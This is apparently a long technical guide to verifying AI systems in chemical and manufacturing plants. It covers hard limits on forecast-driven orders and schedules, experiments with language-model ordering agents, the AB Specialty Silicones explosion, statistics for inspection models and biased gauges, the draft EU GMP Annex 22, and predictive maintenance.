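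A scheduling optimiser treats cleaning between batches as lost time. If its developers set the penalty for skipping a clean at €2,000, it will skip the clean whenever a late order would cost more. Residue from one product can then react with the next, even if each is harmless alone.

Delays in maintenance are harder to notice. A plant might postpone the annual test of a shutdown valve from July to August because it is busy, and then to the autumn because of a large order. If the interval between tests grows from one year to two, the valve's average chance of failing when needed doubles, even though nobody has modified the valve.

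A higher forecast can also raise the daily production target. Operators may meet it by running the process hotter or faster, and in some plants software passes the target on. *Implementing the ISO 15746 Standard for Chemical Process Optimization* (Shao, Denno and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated an automated optimiser at level 2 that took its goals from level 3. An optimiser like this needs its own equipment limits because the sales forecast contains none.

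### A 28-tonne delivery to a tank with room for 25

Exceeding a storage limit is the easiest of these hazards to calculate. Suppose the resin plant keeps a flammable raw material in a tank with a limit of 50 tonnes. The tank now holds 25 tonnes, and a delivery of 20 tonnes is on order, which would bring the stock to 45. The model then revises its forecast upward, and the planning software raises the delivery to 28 tonnes, which brings the planned stock to 53.

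| Check | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the present stock within the limit? | 25 is below 50 | Passes |
| Would the delivery fit in an empty tank? | 28 is below 50 | Passes |
| Has the order changed by less than 50%? | 20 to 28 is 40% | Passes |
| Do present stock and all open deliveries fit together? | 25 + 28 = 53 | Rejects |

Only the last check catches the error. It has to run between steps 1 and 2, after the last program that can change the quantity and before the order reaches the supplier. It also has to run on every amendment, because the 20-tonne order was correct when the plant placed it, and software that checks only new orders would let the increase through.

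Planning software normally subtracts the material the plant is expected to use before the tanker arrives. If that is 6 tonnes, the software calculates 47 tonnes and the order passes. But the expected use comes from the same forecast that triggered the order. If the customer cancels, the tanker arrives at a tank that still holds 25 tonnes. For a hazardous material, it is safer to count stock and open deliveries in full, without subtracting expected use. However, this makes deliveries smaller and more frequent, and each one requires another hose connection that can leak. Process safety engineers should therefore set this rule, not the purchasing department.

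The operator should make a second check at the unloading bay by comparing the tank gauge with the delivery note, because the stock figure in the ERP system may be wrong. Refusing the delivery at this stage leaves a loaded tanker at the gate, so the plant should not rely on this check alone. If both checks fail, an independent high-level trip should close the inlet valve.

### How forecast errors grow along a supply chain

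The plant in this example received a modest revision. Companies further from the final customer often see much larger ones, because each company in the chain adjusts its stock as well as its orders. Researchers call this the bullwhip effect.

Suppose a distributor keeps four weeks of forecast demand in stock and uses last week's sales as its forecast. When weekly sales rise from 100 drums to 110, the distributor orders 150 drums, enough to replace the 110 it sold and raise its stock from 400 to 440. The resin plant follows the same rule, so it orders raw material for 350 drums, enough to replace the 150 it sold and add 200 to its stock. A 10% rise in sales has caused a 250% rise in raw material orders. If sales return to 100 the following week, the distributor orders 60 drums and the plant orders nothing.

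*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) reviews the known causes of the effect, including forecasting, ordering in large lots, rationing and price changes. In laboratory experiments, the effect persisted even after researchers removed all four, partly because people did not fully count what they had already ordered, just as a buyer who forgets the 20 tonnes on the road will order them again.

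### Language-model agents that place orders

Several research teams have tested whether language models make better buyers. Most use the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order from one another and every shipment takes time.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a language model in each of the four roles and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students. Their best configuration, based on the small model Qwen-3 4B, had costs up to 80% lower than those of the student teams. But results varied widely over 30 identical runs. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst run. Orders differed from run to run even when customers bought exactly four units every week, and the differences grew over time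 and were larger closer to the factory.

Long and colleagues found that asking a model many times and taking the most frequent answer, a common remedy for random errors, did not help with either 10 or 100 answers per decision. They conclude that the models lacked a stable ordering policy, so more samples repeated the same faulty reasoning. A hard spending cap worked better. For Qwen-3 4B, it reduced the average cost by 22% and the worst by 45%, and roughly halved the variation. However, they set the cap at twice total customer demand, which a real company would not know in advance. Further training on costs across the whole chain reduced the average cost from 1,585 to 952, while training each agent only on its own costs gave worse results than no further training.

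*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that agents decide more consistently than people but, like people, are short-sighted and contribute to the bullwhip effect. Even if an agent's decisions vary less than a person's, they may still vary too much for it to order hazardous material unsupervised.

In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), three small models ran a simulated four-company supply chain, in some games with a fire at the supplier. A separate program blocked any order that exceeded a truckload, the company's cash or its production capacity. It blocked at most 7 of each model's 288 decisions. The agents still amplified swings in demand. Retailers' orders had 7 to 25 times the variance of customer demand, and suppliers' orders had 13 to 179 times. The agents often ordered nothing for several periods and then bought a large lot, which is hard to manage if the goods must be stored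 in a tank.

The most useful findings in Amar's pilot are about the testing itself. When a call to a model failed, the software recorded an order of zero, which happened in 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 288 decisions in the first round. In a HAZOP, this failure would come under the guideword "missing". Amar also reran games with the same demand and no failed calls, and in one pair of runs with GPT-6 Luna, amplification at the supplier was 8 the first time and 134 the second.

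Joo and colleagues tested larger and newer models on a typhoon warning written in words, which a fixed formula cannot read for itself. On day 11, the agents received a warning that a port had a 50% chance of closing for three days. On day 15, an update changed the chance to 70% or 30%. They compared the agents with a simple rule in which only the importer stocks up, by the expected shortage, which is 6 units at first (0.5 × 3 days × 4 units a day).

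| Model | Extra orders, as a multiple of the rule's (70% update) | Added cost per run | Share of goods already on order that agents counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 | 17 | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 | 26 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 | 62 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 | 169 | 27% at most |

On average, no chain benefited from the warning, even when the port did close. With only ten demand patterns, the added costs for the two GPT models could be due to chance, but the added costs for the Claude models are clear. False alarms caused 44% to 90% of the losses. In the 12 days after a false alarm, the agents' chains held 1.3 to 3.8 times as much surplus stock as the rule's chain. Surplus stock only adds cost in a simulation, but a chemical plant must also store it safely. All four models ran at low reasoning effort with one wording of the prompt, so other settings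 might give better results.

The 80% saving over students is a weak argument for letting an agent place orders, because in normal weather the supply chains that Joo and colleagues tested cost 4% to 77% more than chains using a textbook ordering formula. The formula is the better choice for routine replenishment, and a language model could read the warnings and report them to a planner.

### Language-model agents that write schedules

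An order can be a little or a lot too large, but a schedule that breaks even one rule may be impossible or dangerous to run. *PlanningBench* (2026) gives an example in which a model planned to use 177 kg of raw material on a day when only 174 kg was available, and still left one batch of an order unfinished. Adding up the planned material use and comparing it with the available stock would have caught the shortage.

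The wording of a problem also affects the schedules that models produce, although it should not. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems in varied phrasings. Rewording a problem without changing its meaning reduced the share of schedules that obeyed all the rules.

It is safer to have the language model write the rules in a formal language and a conventional solver find a schedule that satisfies them. Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, tried this on six industrial problems with three models. A single request produced a script that ran correctly 14.8% of the time, and a team of agents raised this to 59.3%. But the solver enforces only the rules it receives, so if the agents leave out the cleaning rule, it will return a schedule without any cleaning. Another program still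 has to check the schedule against the plant's own list of rules.

### The explosion at AB Specialty Silicones

On 3 May 2019 an explosion destroyed a production building in Waukegan, Illinois, and killed four workers. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated. The case is relevant because it began with ordinary decisions about scheduling and materials, although AI was not involved. Operators moved and pumped the chemicals by hand, following a printed batch ticket.

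CSB's *Chemical Reaction, Hydrogen Release, Explosion, and Fire at AB Specialty Silicones* (2021) explains that the company had scheduled two batches of a waterproofing emulsion back to back. The main ingredient, a silicone polymer called XL 10, releases hydrogen on contact with a base. The first batch was too acidic, so the quality department had operators add potassium hydroxide, a strong base, to the finished product. Afterwards, the operators probably left the remaining drums in the work area, as was normal between consecutive batches.

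The second batch needed eight drums of XL 10. Two or three drums of potassium hydroxide were still there, so up to eleven nearly identical blue drums stood near the tank, with small labels to tell them apart. An experienced operator pumped in the wrong one. The mixture foamed over and filled the building with colourless, odourless hydrogen. There was no working gas detector, and the gas ignited while workers were trying to ventilate the building.

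The company already required two people to check each material and initial the ticket. It put this rule in writing after a near miss in March and retrained the staff on 17 April, about two weeks before the explosion. The CSB lists failure to follow this rule among several possible causes but found too little evidence to rank them.

Better planning software might not have helped, because the batch ticket did not list potassium hydroxide. A program that compared the listed ingredients would have found no conflict, and an optimiser would have rated the back-to-back schedule highly because it saves a changeover. A useful compatibility check has to include everything that could be near the vessel, such as leftovers, cleaning agents and chemicals for correcting a finished batch. The information was easy to find. The CSB entered the two types of chemical in the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, a free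 public tool, which predicted that they could produce hydrogen.

The agent experiments show that agents make quantity errors, and this investigation shows that one wrong drum can cause an explosion in a plant with weak material checks. Neither documents an accident caused by an AI forecast or schedule.

### Tests and limits before release

The first test is a back-test, in which engineers give the model only the data that existed on a certain date and compare its plan with what happened next. Average accuracy over two years can hide one very bad month, so they should choose unusual periods, such as a supplier's bankruptcy, a long shutdown, the loss of a large customer, or a warning about a problem that never occurred. They should also convert each forecast into physical quantities, such as the highest tank level and the number of missed cleans, because a model with a smaller forecasting error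 can still produce a higher peak tank level.

Testing a language-model agent requires repeated runs of the same case, with failed calls counted separately. After thirty runs without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about one in ten, at 95% confidence. Testing alone therefore cannot justify letting an agent order hazardous material.

A separate program should check each plan against a table of fixed limits. The table should cover tank capacities, pairs of products that need cleaning between them, test dates for safety equipment and maximum production rates. It should also include site totals for listed chemicals, because US safety rules for them apply at or above a threshold quantity, as the CSB notes. Process safety engineers should own the table, and a planner's password should not be enough to change it. If the model returns no output, the program should keep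 the last approved plan and alert a planner rather than order zero.

Limits on change catch a different kind of error, but a series of permitted changes can add up to a large one. If the plant allows an order to grow by 20% a week, the 20-tonne delivery can rise to 24 tonnes, which gives a stock of 49 tonnes and passes. A week later it can rise to 28.8 tonnes, and the stock would be 53.8 tonnes. The plant therefore needs a limit on the total change since a person last approved the order, as well as the absolute limit on the tank. A similar rule can freeze the schedule for the next two days, so that a late revision cannot cancel a clean that operators are preparing.

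At the vessel, operators should scan the bar code on every container. According to industry guidance that the CSB cites, some companies connect the scanner to a control system that continues the process only if the correct materials are present. In the March near miss, an employee checked the label on the first of two drums and discovered that the second was wrong only after starting to empty it. Scanning doesn't detect a mislabeled container, so a new supplier's material still needs a laboratory test.

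A chemist or process engineer who knows the reaction should approve every new substitution before step 4, because control recipes follow automatically after that. A planner can't fill this role, since they can confirm only that the substitute is in stock. Each approval should cover one substitute in one recipe and one type of vessel. Software may then reuse that combination until the supplier, the recipe or the equipment changes.

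## Checking AI inspection before it accepts parts or adjusts a process

Even with the right materials and a sound schedule, a machine makes some bad parts. Many factories use a camera and a learned model to find them. The model's output can determine whether a part is pushed off the conveyor, a batch leaves the plant or the machine's settings change. The main example here is a hypothetical factory whose lathes make a million steel pistons a year for car brakes. The factory uses cameras to find scratches and cracks, and an optical gauge to measure each piston's diameter.

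### From an image to a verdict

An inspection model gives each image a score, and a threshold turns the score into "accept" or "reject". Defective parts are rare and varied, so developers often train the model on good parts alone. The score then measures how unusual a new part looks. Researchers call this approach anomaly detection.

*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. A general-purpose vision network converts each small patch of an image into a list of numbers describing its appearance. During set-up, the software stores the lists from photographs of good parts. For each new photograph, it measures how far each patch's list is from the nearest stored lists and marks any patch whose distance exceeds the threshold.

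To set the threshold, Roming and colleagues hold back one-eighth of the photographs of good parts and run the model on them. They set the threshold at 1.3 to 1.5 times the value that 95% of the distances fall below. Because they use no defective parts in this step, the threshold limits false alarms on good parts, but nobody yet knows how many defects will pass. In their tests, the method often missed broken wall plugs, empty vials and thin scratches on cans. On one set of can images it located none of the defects, although Roming and colleagues describe these as barely visible to the human eye.

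### What the threshold trades

A lower threshold catches more defects but also scraps more good parts. The false-accept rate is the share of defective parts the model passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of good parts it rejects. Suppose 0.2% of the million pistons are defective and both rates are 1%.

| | Defective | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 2,000 | 998,000 |
| Accepted | 20 | 988,020 |
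| Rejected | 1,980 | 9,980 |

About five out of six rejected pistons are good. Someone who re-checks the reject bin will soon learn this and may start putting pistons back after a quick glance. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing a threshold, because this model is right 99% of the time and one that accepted every piston would be right 99.8% of the time. The choice depends on the consequences of each kind of error. If a piston costs €4, the false rejects cost about €40,000 a year, which is very little to pay to avoid 20 cracks but a lot if the defects are only cosmetic scratches.

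Researchers usually report AUROC instead. This is the chance that a model scores a random defective part higher than a random good one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. It does not describe performance at any particular threshold. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a study from Intel and the car-parts supplier Valeo, added a more practical measure, the share of good parts that pass when the threshold lets through 2% of bad ones.

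One of their datasets contains 5,000 production images of a single product with more than 20 types of defect. PatchCore, a widely used model, had an AUROC of 88.0% on it but passed only 16.5% of the good parts. The best of the eight methods passed 27.6%, so a factory using it would reject nearly three out of four good parts. Two other methods, trained on 1,000 images of real defects, passed 21.3% and 12.5%.

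These results may understate the methods' performance, because Baitieva and colleagues shrank the images to 256 × 256 pixels. Doubling the width and height raised PatchCore's average across three datasets from 40.9% to 60.0%, though three of the eight methods got worse.

### Proving a false-accept rate

To show that the false-accept rate really is below 1%, the piston factory has to test the model on pistons that it knows to be defective. If the true rate is *p*, the model catches any one of them with probability 1 − *p*, and catches *n* independent ones in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a model with a rate of 1% must have no more than a 5% chance of getting through the test without a miss:

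0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.07

The factory therefore needs to test the AI on 299 defective pistons with no misses, or on 473 if it allows one miss. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 defective pistons with no misses. The same formula gives the earlier figures of about 300 demands for a safety function and 30 runs for an ordering agent.

A model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of passing the zero-miss test. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a miss rate of about 0.017%. If the team retests with another 299 pistons after each failure, a model with a miss rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The team should therefore decide in advance how many attempts it will allow and record each one.

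The samples must also be independent. Ten photographs of one scratched piston provide little more evidence than one photograph, and 299 pistons scratched by the same chipped tool provide little more than one piston. At a defect rate of 0.2%, the factory has to examine about 150,000 pistons to find 299 defective ones. It can't use the model to find them, because the sample would then contain only defects the model can detect. Human inspectors are also an imperfect reference. Baitieva and colleagues cite older research in which people missed up to 25% of certain defect types.

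### Rare, new and dangerous defects

A set of 299 defective pistons might contain 290 with scratches and nine with cracks. If the model finds all of them, the factory can claim an overall miss rate below 1% for that mixture. For cracks alone, the miss rate could still be up to 28% at the same level of confidence, because the test included only nine. The test report therefore needs to give a separate miss rate and sample count for each type of defect.

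If one defective piston in a hundred is cracked, the factory makes about 20 cracked pistons a year and would need 15 years to collect 299. It could damage pistons on purpose, but Baitieva and colleagues warn that laboratory defects often lack the variety found on a production line. For a defect that could make brakes fail, it may be better not to rely on the camera at all. An eddy-current test can check every piston separately, detecting cracks by how they disturb an electric current in the metal.

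There are no samples of defect types that have never occurred. A team can roughly estimate how well the model would detect them by developing it without any images of one known type, then testing it on that type. Repeating this for each known type gives a range of results, though a new defect may differ more from the known types than they differ from each other.

### Changed light, cameras and backgrounds

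These figures apply only to the test conditions. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, measured how much a change in lighting or camera position affects defect detection. They used photographs of five products in which the defects are missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They left each test image unchanged, darkened it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrank it by 5%, 10% or 15%, as if someone had moved the camera back. They assigned these seven conditions at random, repeated the assignment 100 times and averaged the results.

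| Model | AUROC, original images | AUROC, mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 93.2% | 92.5% |

The two models that did best on the original images lost the most points, for different reasons. SALAD lost 34.1 points, 23.3 of them because its scores shifted with the lighting and camera position. A plant could recover many of those by setting a separate threshold for each condition. CSAD lost 29.6 points, 22.7 of them even when all the images shared one condition. A new threshold can't recover those, so the plant would have to keep the lighting and camera as they were in training.

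Efe and Temizel trained their own classifier on good images and on copies that an AI image editor had altered to show specific faults. Its results held up even though they trained it on no darkened or shrunken images. They simulated these changes, however, and make no claim about real ones. In *Robust AD*, Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025) built a benchmark from real changes to fill that gap.

Real changes in imaging conditions sometimes reduce accuracy less than simulated ones. Baitieva and colleagues tested models on photographs of aircraft engine blades taken with different backgrounds, lighting and camera angles. The most accurate model, MMR, fell from 84.8% to 81.8%, but GLASS fell from 72.7% to 55.6%. When they simulated noise, blur, shadows and other disturbances on three other datasets, PatchCore fell from 91.6% to 74.4% and RD4AD from 90.7% to 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

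Comparisons between benchmarks can exaggerate the effect of such changes. *SPARC* (2026) reports that PatchCore reaches 99.1% on the older MVTec AD benchmark and 71.0% on the engine blades, but cautions that the products and defects also differ. In tests by Baitieva and colleagues, PatchCore scored 71.9% on the blades before any of these changes, so most of the gap probably comes from the harder task.

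An average score can also hide poor results on a particular product. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that the benchmark MVTec AD 2 includes photographs of each scene under at least four lighting conditions, and that the model MSFlow lost 51.1% on a measure of how well it locates defects. Roming and colleagues did much better on the same benchmark. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of defective pixels found with the share of marked pixels that are truly defective, fell only from 57.4% to 54.4%. But their score for metal cans fell from 11.6% to 0.4%, while their score for rice rose slightly. For a maker of shiny steel pistons, the result for cans is more relevant than the average.

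*Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds in a standard set of images, which lowered performance by 1.7 to 16 points and in some cases changed the ranking of the models. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compared two versions of one model under changed lighting. In one condition, the version with the smaller drop in telling good images from bad had the larger drop in locating defects, 9.3 points against 4.3 for the other version. This comparison used a single training run and very few images, but a plant that uses defect locations, for example to guide a grinding robot, should test separately how well the model locates defects.

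The tests described here changed the lighting, camera, background or image quality, but not the product's material. A factory that switches to a duller steel needs its own trial. The team should keep the threshold constant while it dims the lamp, moves the camera a few millimetres and runs pistons of the new steel, counting false rejects and missed defects each time. In the experiments by Efe and Temizel, darker images raised the scores of good parts, so a failing lamp may first cause more false rejects. If an operator raises the threshold to keep the line moving, the system may let defects through after someone replaces the lamp. A later section covers monitoring for such drift in service.

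### How the verdict moves equipment

On the piston line, the camera photographs each piston a short distance before the reject gate, so the controller has to match each result to the right piston. If the conveyor slips, the gate removes a neighbouring piston and lets the defective one through. If the gate moves only on a "reject" signal, every piston passes while the model is down. It is safer to divert pistons by default and let each one through only after a fresh "accept" for that piston. When the model is down, uninspected pistons then go into the reject bin instead of into brakes. Sending a marked defective piston down the line every shift tests the whole chain, including the gate, whereas a software test covers only the model.

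The plant may also use the model's verdicts to release a batch. For example, the MES might ship a pallet of 5,000 pistons if the model rejected fewer than 1% of them. But defects tend to come in runs. A chipped tool can put the same fine scratch on every piston for two hours, and if the model misses that kind of scratch, the pallet will have an unusually low reject rate. Such a run can't be predicted from the yearly average of 20 missed defects. Release should therefore depend on some evidence from outside the model, such as laboratory checks on pistons from the start and end of the batch.

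A plant can also feed measurements back to the machine. As the lathe's cutting tool wears, the pistons come out slightly too large, and software corrects this by moving the tool inward by a few micrometres. Automatic correction reduces scrap, but an error in the gauge can then make the lathe cut pistons to the wrong size, as well as causing them to be mislabelled.

### A biased gauge in control of a lathe

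Suppose the target diameter is 20.000 mm, with a tolerance of ±0.010 mm. A film of coolant on the lens makes the optical gauge read 0.016 mm low. After each piston, the software moves the tool to correct half the measured error.

| Piston | True diameter (mm) | Gauge reading (mm) | Verdict | Actual condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.000 | 19.984 | Reject | Good |
| 2 | 20.008 | 19.992 | Accept | Good |
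| 3 | 20.012 | 19.996 | Accept | Too large |
| 4 | 20.014 | 19.998 | Accept | Too large |
| 5 | 20.015 | 19.999 | Accept | Too large |
| Later | 20.016 | 20.000 | Accept | Too large |

The reading equals the true diameter plus the gauge's bias. The software keeps correcting until the reading equals the target, at which point:

true diameter = target − bias = 20.000 − (−0.016) = 20.016 mm

The dashboard then displays exactly 20.000. Without the automatic correction, the lathe would have kept making good pistons and the gauge would have rejected them all, so someone would have investigated. With the correction, the only symptom is one rejected piston. If the film builds up slowly, by a micrometre a day, there may be no rejects at all.

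The same thing can happen with a camera model. Suppose software lowers an oven's temperature whenever the model reports scorched parts. A dim lamp can make good parts look scorched, which leads the software to underbake the parts that follow. Once those parts look pale enough to pass, the reject rate returns to normal.

### Exposing and limiting the bias

The simplest remedy is a reference part. The factory measures one piston in a laboratory, say at 20.000 mm, and runs it through the gauge every hour. A reading of 19.984 mm reveals the bias. The reference piston has to go through the same station as the others, with the same lighting and coolant spray. If a technician wipes the lens before each check, that removes the fault the check should find. If a check fails, the factory should hold every piston gauged since the last check that passed, which is about 250 pistons with two shifts a day.

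An independent gauge can reveal errors that a single reference part does not, such as a bias that appears only on shiny pistons. An operator could measure a few pistons with a contact gauge once an hour and compare the results with the optical readings. If a technician calibrated both gauges against the same faulty master, their readings will match but be wrong.

The tool position is also useful evidence and belongs on the dashboard next to the diameter. In the example, the software moved the tool outward, but correcting for wear requires moving it inward. A gauge that read high would be harder to spot from the tool position, because the correction would look like one for ordinary wear.

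The factory should also limit the total correction since the last independent check. With a limit of 0.005 mm, a bias can't push good pistons out of tolerance if the check left them near the target. The limit makes more frequent checks necessary. If wear alone requires 0.020 mm of correction per shift, the line needs four checks per shift. The software should stop the lathe when the total correction reaches the limit, because the tool will continue to wear. Limits on setpoints, which a later section covers, follow the same logic.

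A second threshold on the camera's score can create a middle band for uncertain cases. Pistons in this band go to a locked rack for a person to examine, and the MES must not count them as finished stock. If 1% of pistons fall in the band, the factory needs staff to examine about 40 each working day, or the rack will fill up. Quarantine only helps when the model's score reflects its uncertainty, because a defective piston that scores as normal bypasses the rack.

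### The draft EU rules for medicines

The most detailed regulatory text on this subject is the draft of a new annex on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines for drug manufacturers. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates.

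The consultation on Annex 22 ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027. The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The current text is therefore the consultation draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, which manufacturers should not treat as a rule in force.

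The draft covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a camera that accepts or rejects vials of an injectable drug. It allows only models that are both static, meaning they do not learn during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. A manufacturer may retrain a vial model and install the new version, but it has to document the change and assess whether to repeat the test. Models that keep learning during use, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

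The draft's exclusion of language models may not last. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that many commenters opposed a categorical ban and wanted rules based on risk. EMA then held a workshop from 30 June to 1 July 2026. The workshop page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, lists questions for experts, including how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits regardless of guardrails. The outcome matters little for a conventional vial camera, because a frozen image model already fits the draft, but it matters more to a company that wants to use a vision-language model for inspection.

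The clauses on test data are the most useful part for any manufacturer, including one that makes pistons.

| Clause | Requirement in the draft | For a vial camera |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 5.1 | Test data covers all subgroups and common and rare variations | Separate sets for glass chips, fibres, cracks and low fill |
| 4.3 | Performance at least as high as in the process the model replaces | The company must first measure how many defects its human inspectors miss |
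| 5.2 | Each subgroup is large enough for adequate statistical confidence | At a 1% limit, 299 defective vials of each type with no misses |
| 5.6 | Generated test data is not recommended | AI-edited images may help in training, but the final test needs real vials |
| 6.1, 6.4 | Test data and objects play no part in training | A vial photographed for training can't return in the test from another angle |
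| 6.3 | A record of which test data the team used, when and how often | Repeated attempts at the zero-miss test become visible |

The 299 in the table comes from the earlier derivation, since the draft sets no numerical limits. A subject expert has to define and document the acceptance criteria before testing starts. The draft also requires the system to record which features of an image led to each decision. A reviewer can then see from a heat map that a model is reacting to a smudge on the label instead of a particle in the liquid. When confidence is very low, the company should consider having the model report "undecided", which corresponds to the quarantine rack. The draft calls for regular monitoring during operation to detect problems such as a deteriorating light.

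A company may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it then has to describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency as it would for any manual process. For critical uses, the person may have to review every output.

Even a full review can miss a systematic error. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, describes a client that used an AI tool to rate the risk of manufacturing incidents. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. But the tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and the company was using it at a packaging site. The tool rated every incident there as low or medium risk, partly because the reports lacked words such as "sterile". Reviewers did not discover that some incidents should have been rated high risk until they compared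 several months of ratings by site. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

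## Checking predictive maintenance before it changes inspections and repairs

Predictive maintenance uses models similar to those in inspection cameras, but to monitor the machine rather than its products. Sensors record vibration, temperature, pressure or motor current, and a model checks these readings for signs of wear so that the plant can repair a part shortly before it breaks. The older approaches are to repair machines after they fail or to service them at fixed intervals. According to *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025), companies that switch to predictive maintenance spend less and have their equipment available more of the time. But part of the saving can come from doing fewer inspections, so a wrong prediction can leave a damaged machine running.

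### Three kinds of prediction

Anomaly detection compares a machine's present readings with its normal behaviour. Failure classification names the likely fault, or estimates whether the machine will fail within a set period. Poland, Ravi and Helian (2026), in *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance*, stress that detecting a present anomaly and forecasting a future fault need different tests. Remaining-life estimation predicts how many days or operating cycles a machine has left. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) describes it as the most advanced stage, because planners can use the number directly to replace fixed service intervals and manage spare parts.

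For a pump that sends cooling water to a resin vessel, the outputs might have these effects.

| Output | Usual next step | What a wrong output could do |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual vibration | A technician measures it by hand, or software stops the pump | A loose sensor cuts off the cooling |
| Bearing failure likely within 30 days | A work order for a new bearing, and a lower pump speed until it arrives | The vessel gets too little cooling for weeks |
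| 140 days of life left | The next inspection moves from day 30 to day 120 | A bearing with 60 days left fails before anyone looks at it |

A technician sent to a pump on a mistaken work order may notice the error, but no technician is sent when maintenance is wrongly deferred. Software may also make the decision to defer. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes maintenance agents that automatically turn remaining-life predictions into schedules and coordinate spare parts. An agent that can do this acts without human approval, even if it isn't connected to a controller.

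Reducing a pump's load or stopping it is a control action, and the plant should analyse it as one. If a disintegrating pump could injure someone, a conventional vibration trip is a better safeguard than a learned model.

### Ten failures among 500 pumps

Suppose a site has 500 pumps, of which 10 will fail within 30 days. The model flags 90% of the pumps that will fail (its sensitivity) and gives false alarms for 5% of the others.

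| | Will fail | Will not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | About 25 | About 34 |
| No warning | 1 | About 465 | About 466 |

Only 27% of the warnings are right. The general formula for this share, called precision, is:

precision = *s* × *p* ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Here *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of machines that will fail. Precision is low because healthy pumps outnumber failing ones by 49 to 1.

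A model whose warnings are wrong nearly three times out of four can still be worth using. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses representative costs for computer-controlled machine tools of $25,000 per missed failure and $500 per false alarm. At those rates, the false alarms cost about $12,000 a month, and the nine correct warnings could prevent breakdowns that would cost $225,000, less the cost of the planned repairs. These figures exclude the cost of injuries. The savings also depend on technicians still taking warnings seriously after 25 wasted visits, which a later section covers.

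Published precision is often much higher than precision in a plant, because test data tends to contain a larger share of failures. The model in *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* (2026) detected 91% of approaching failures in simulated aircraft engines and raised no alarm in 96% of normal cases, with a precision of 78%. Those figures imply that about 13% of the test cases were approaching failure. At 2%, the share among the 500 pumps, the same model's precision would be about 32%. A buyer should ask the vendor for the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, then put the site's own failure rate into the formula.

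Precision also doesn't measure how many failures were missed. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a month of live operation on more than 10,000 graphics processors in a computing cluster. It reports precision but not sensitivity, because the total number of failures was confidential. Reporting only precision is reasonable for an operator who mainly wants to avoid moving work off healthy processors, but a factory could not use such a result to justify cancelling inspections.

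### Whether the warning leaves time for a repair

A correct warning prevents a breakdown only if it comes early enough for the plant to get the part and fit it. Suppose a bearing takes 21 days to arrive, and the plant needs three more days to plan and carry out the repair. Suppose also that the plant runs the model on the first of each month, and that failures are spread evenly over the following 30 days. About seven of the nine correctly flagged pumps will fail before the repair is finished on day 24, even though the model's sensitivity is still 90%.

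Keeping bearings in stock reduces the time needed to three days, so the plant could repair about eight of the nine. Running the model every day would also help if the damage shows early enough. Without a spare, the plant may still be able to switch to a standby pump.

Poland and colleagues chose a forecast period of 30 days because buying parts and planning production take weeks. But they count a forecast as correct if a failure occurs at any time in those 30 days, even the next morning. Their 80% sensitivity at 30 days can therefore include failures that came with much less than a month's notice. A plant that needs 24 days' notice should ask what share of failures the model flagged at least that far ahead.

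### Adding warnings or replacing inspections

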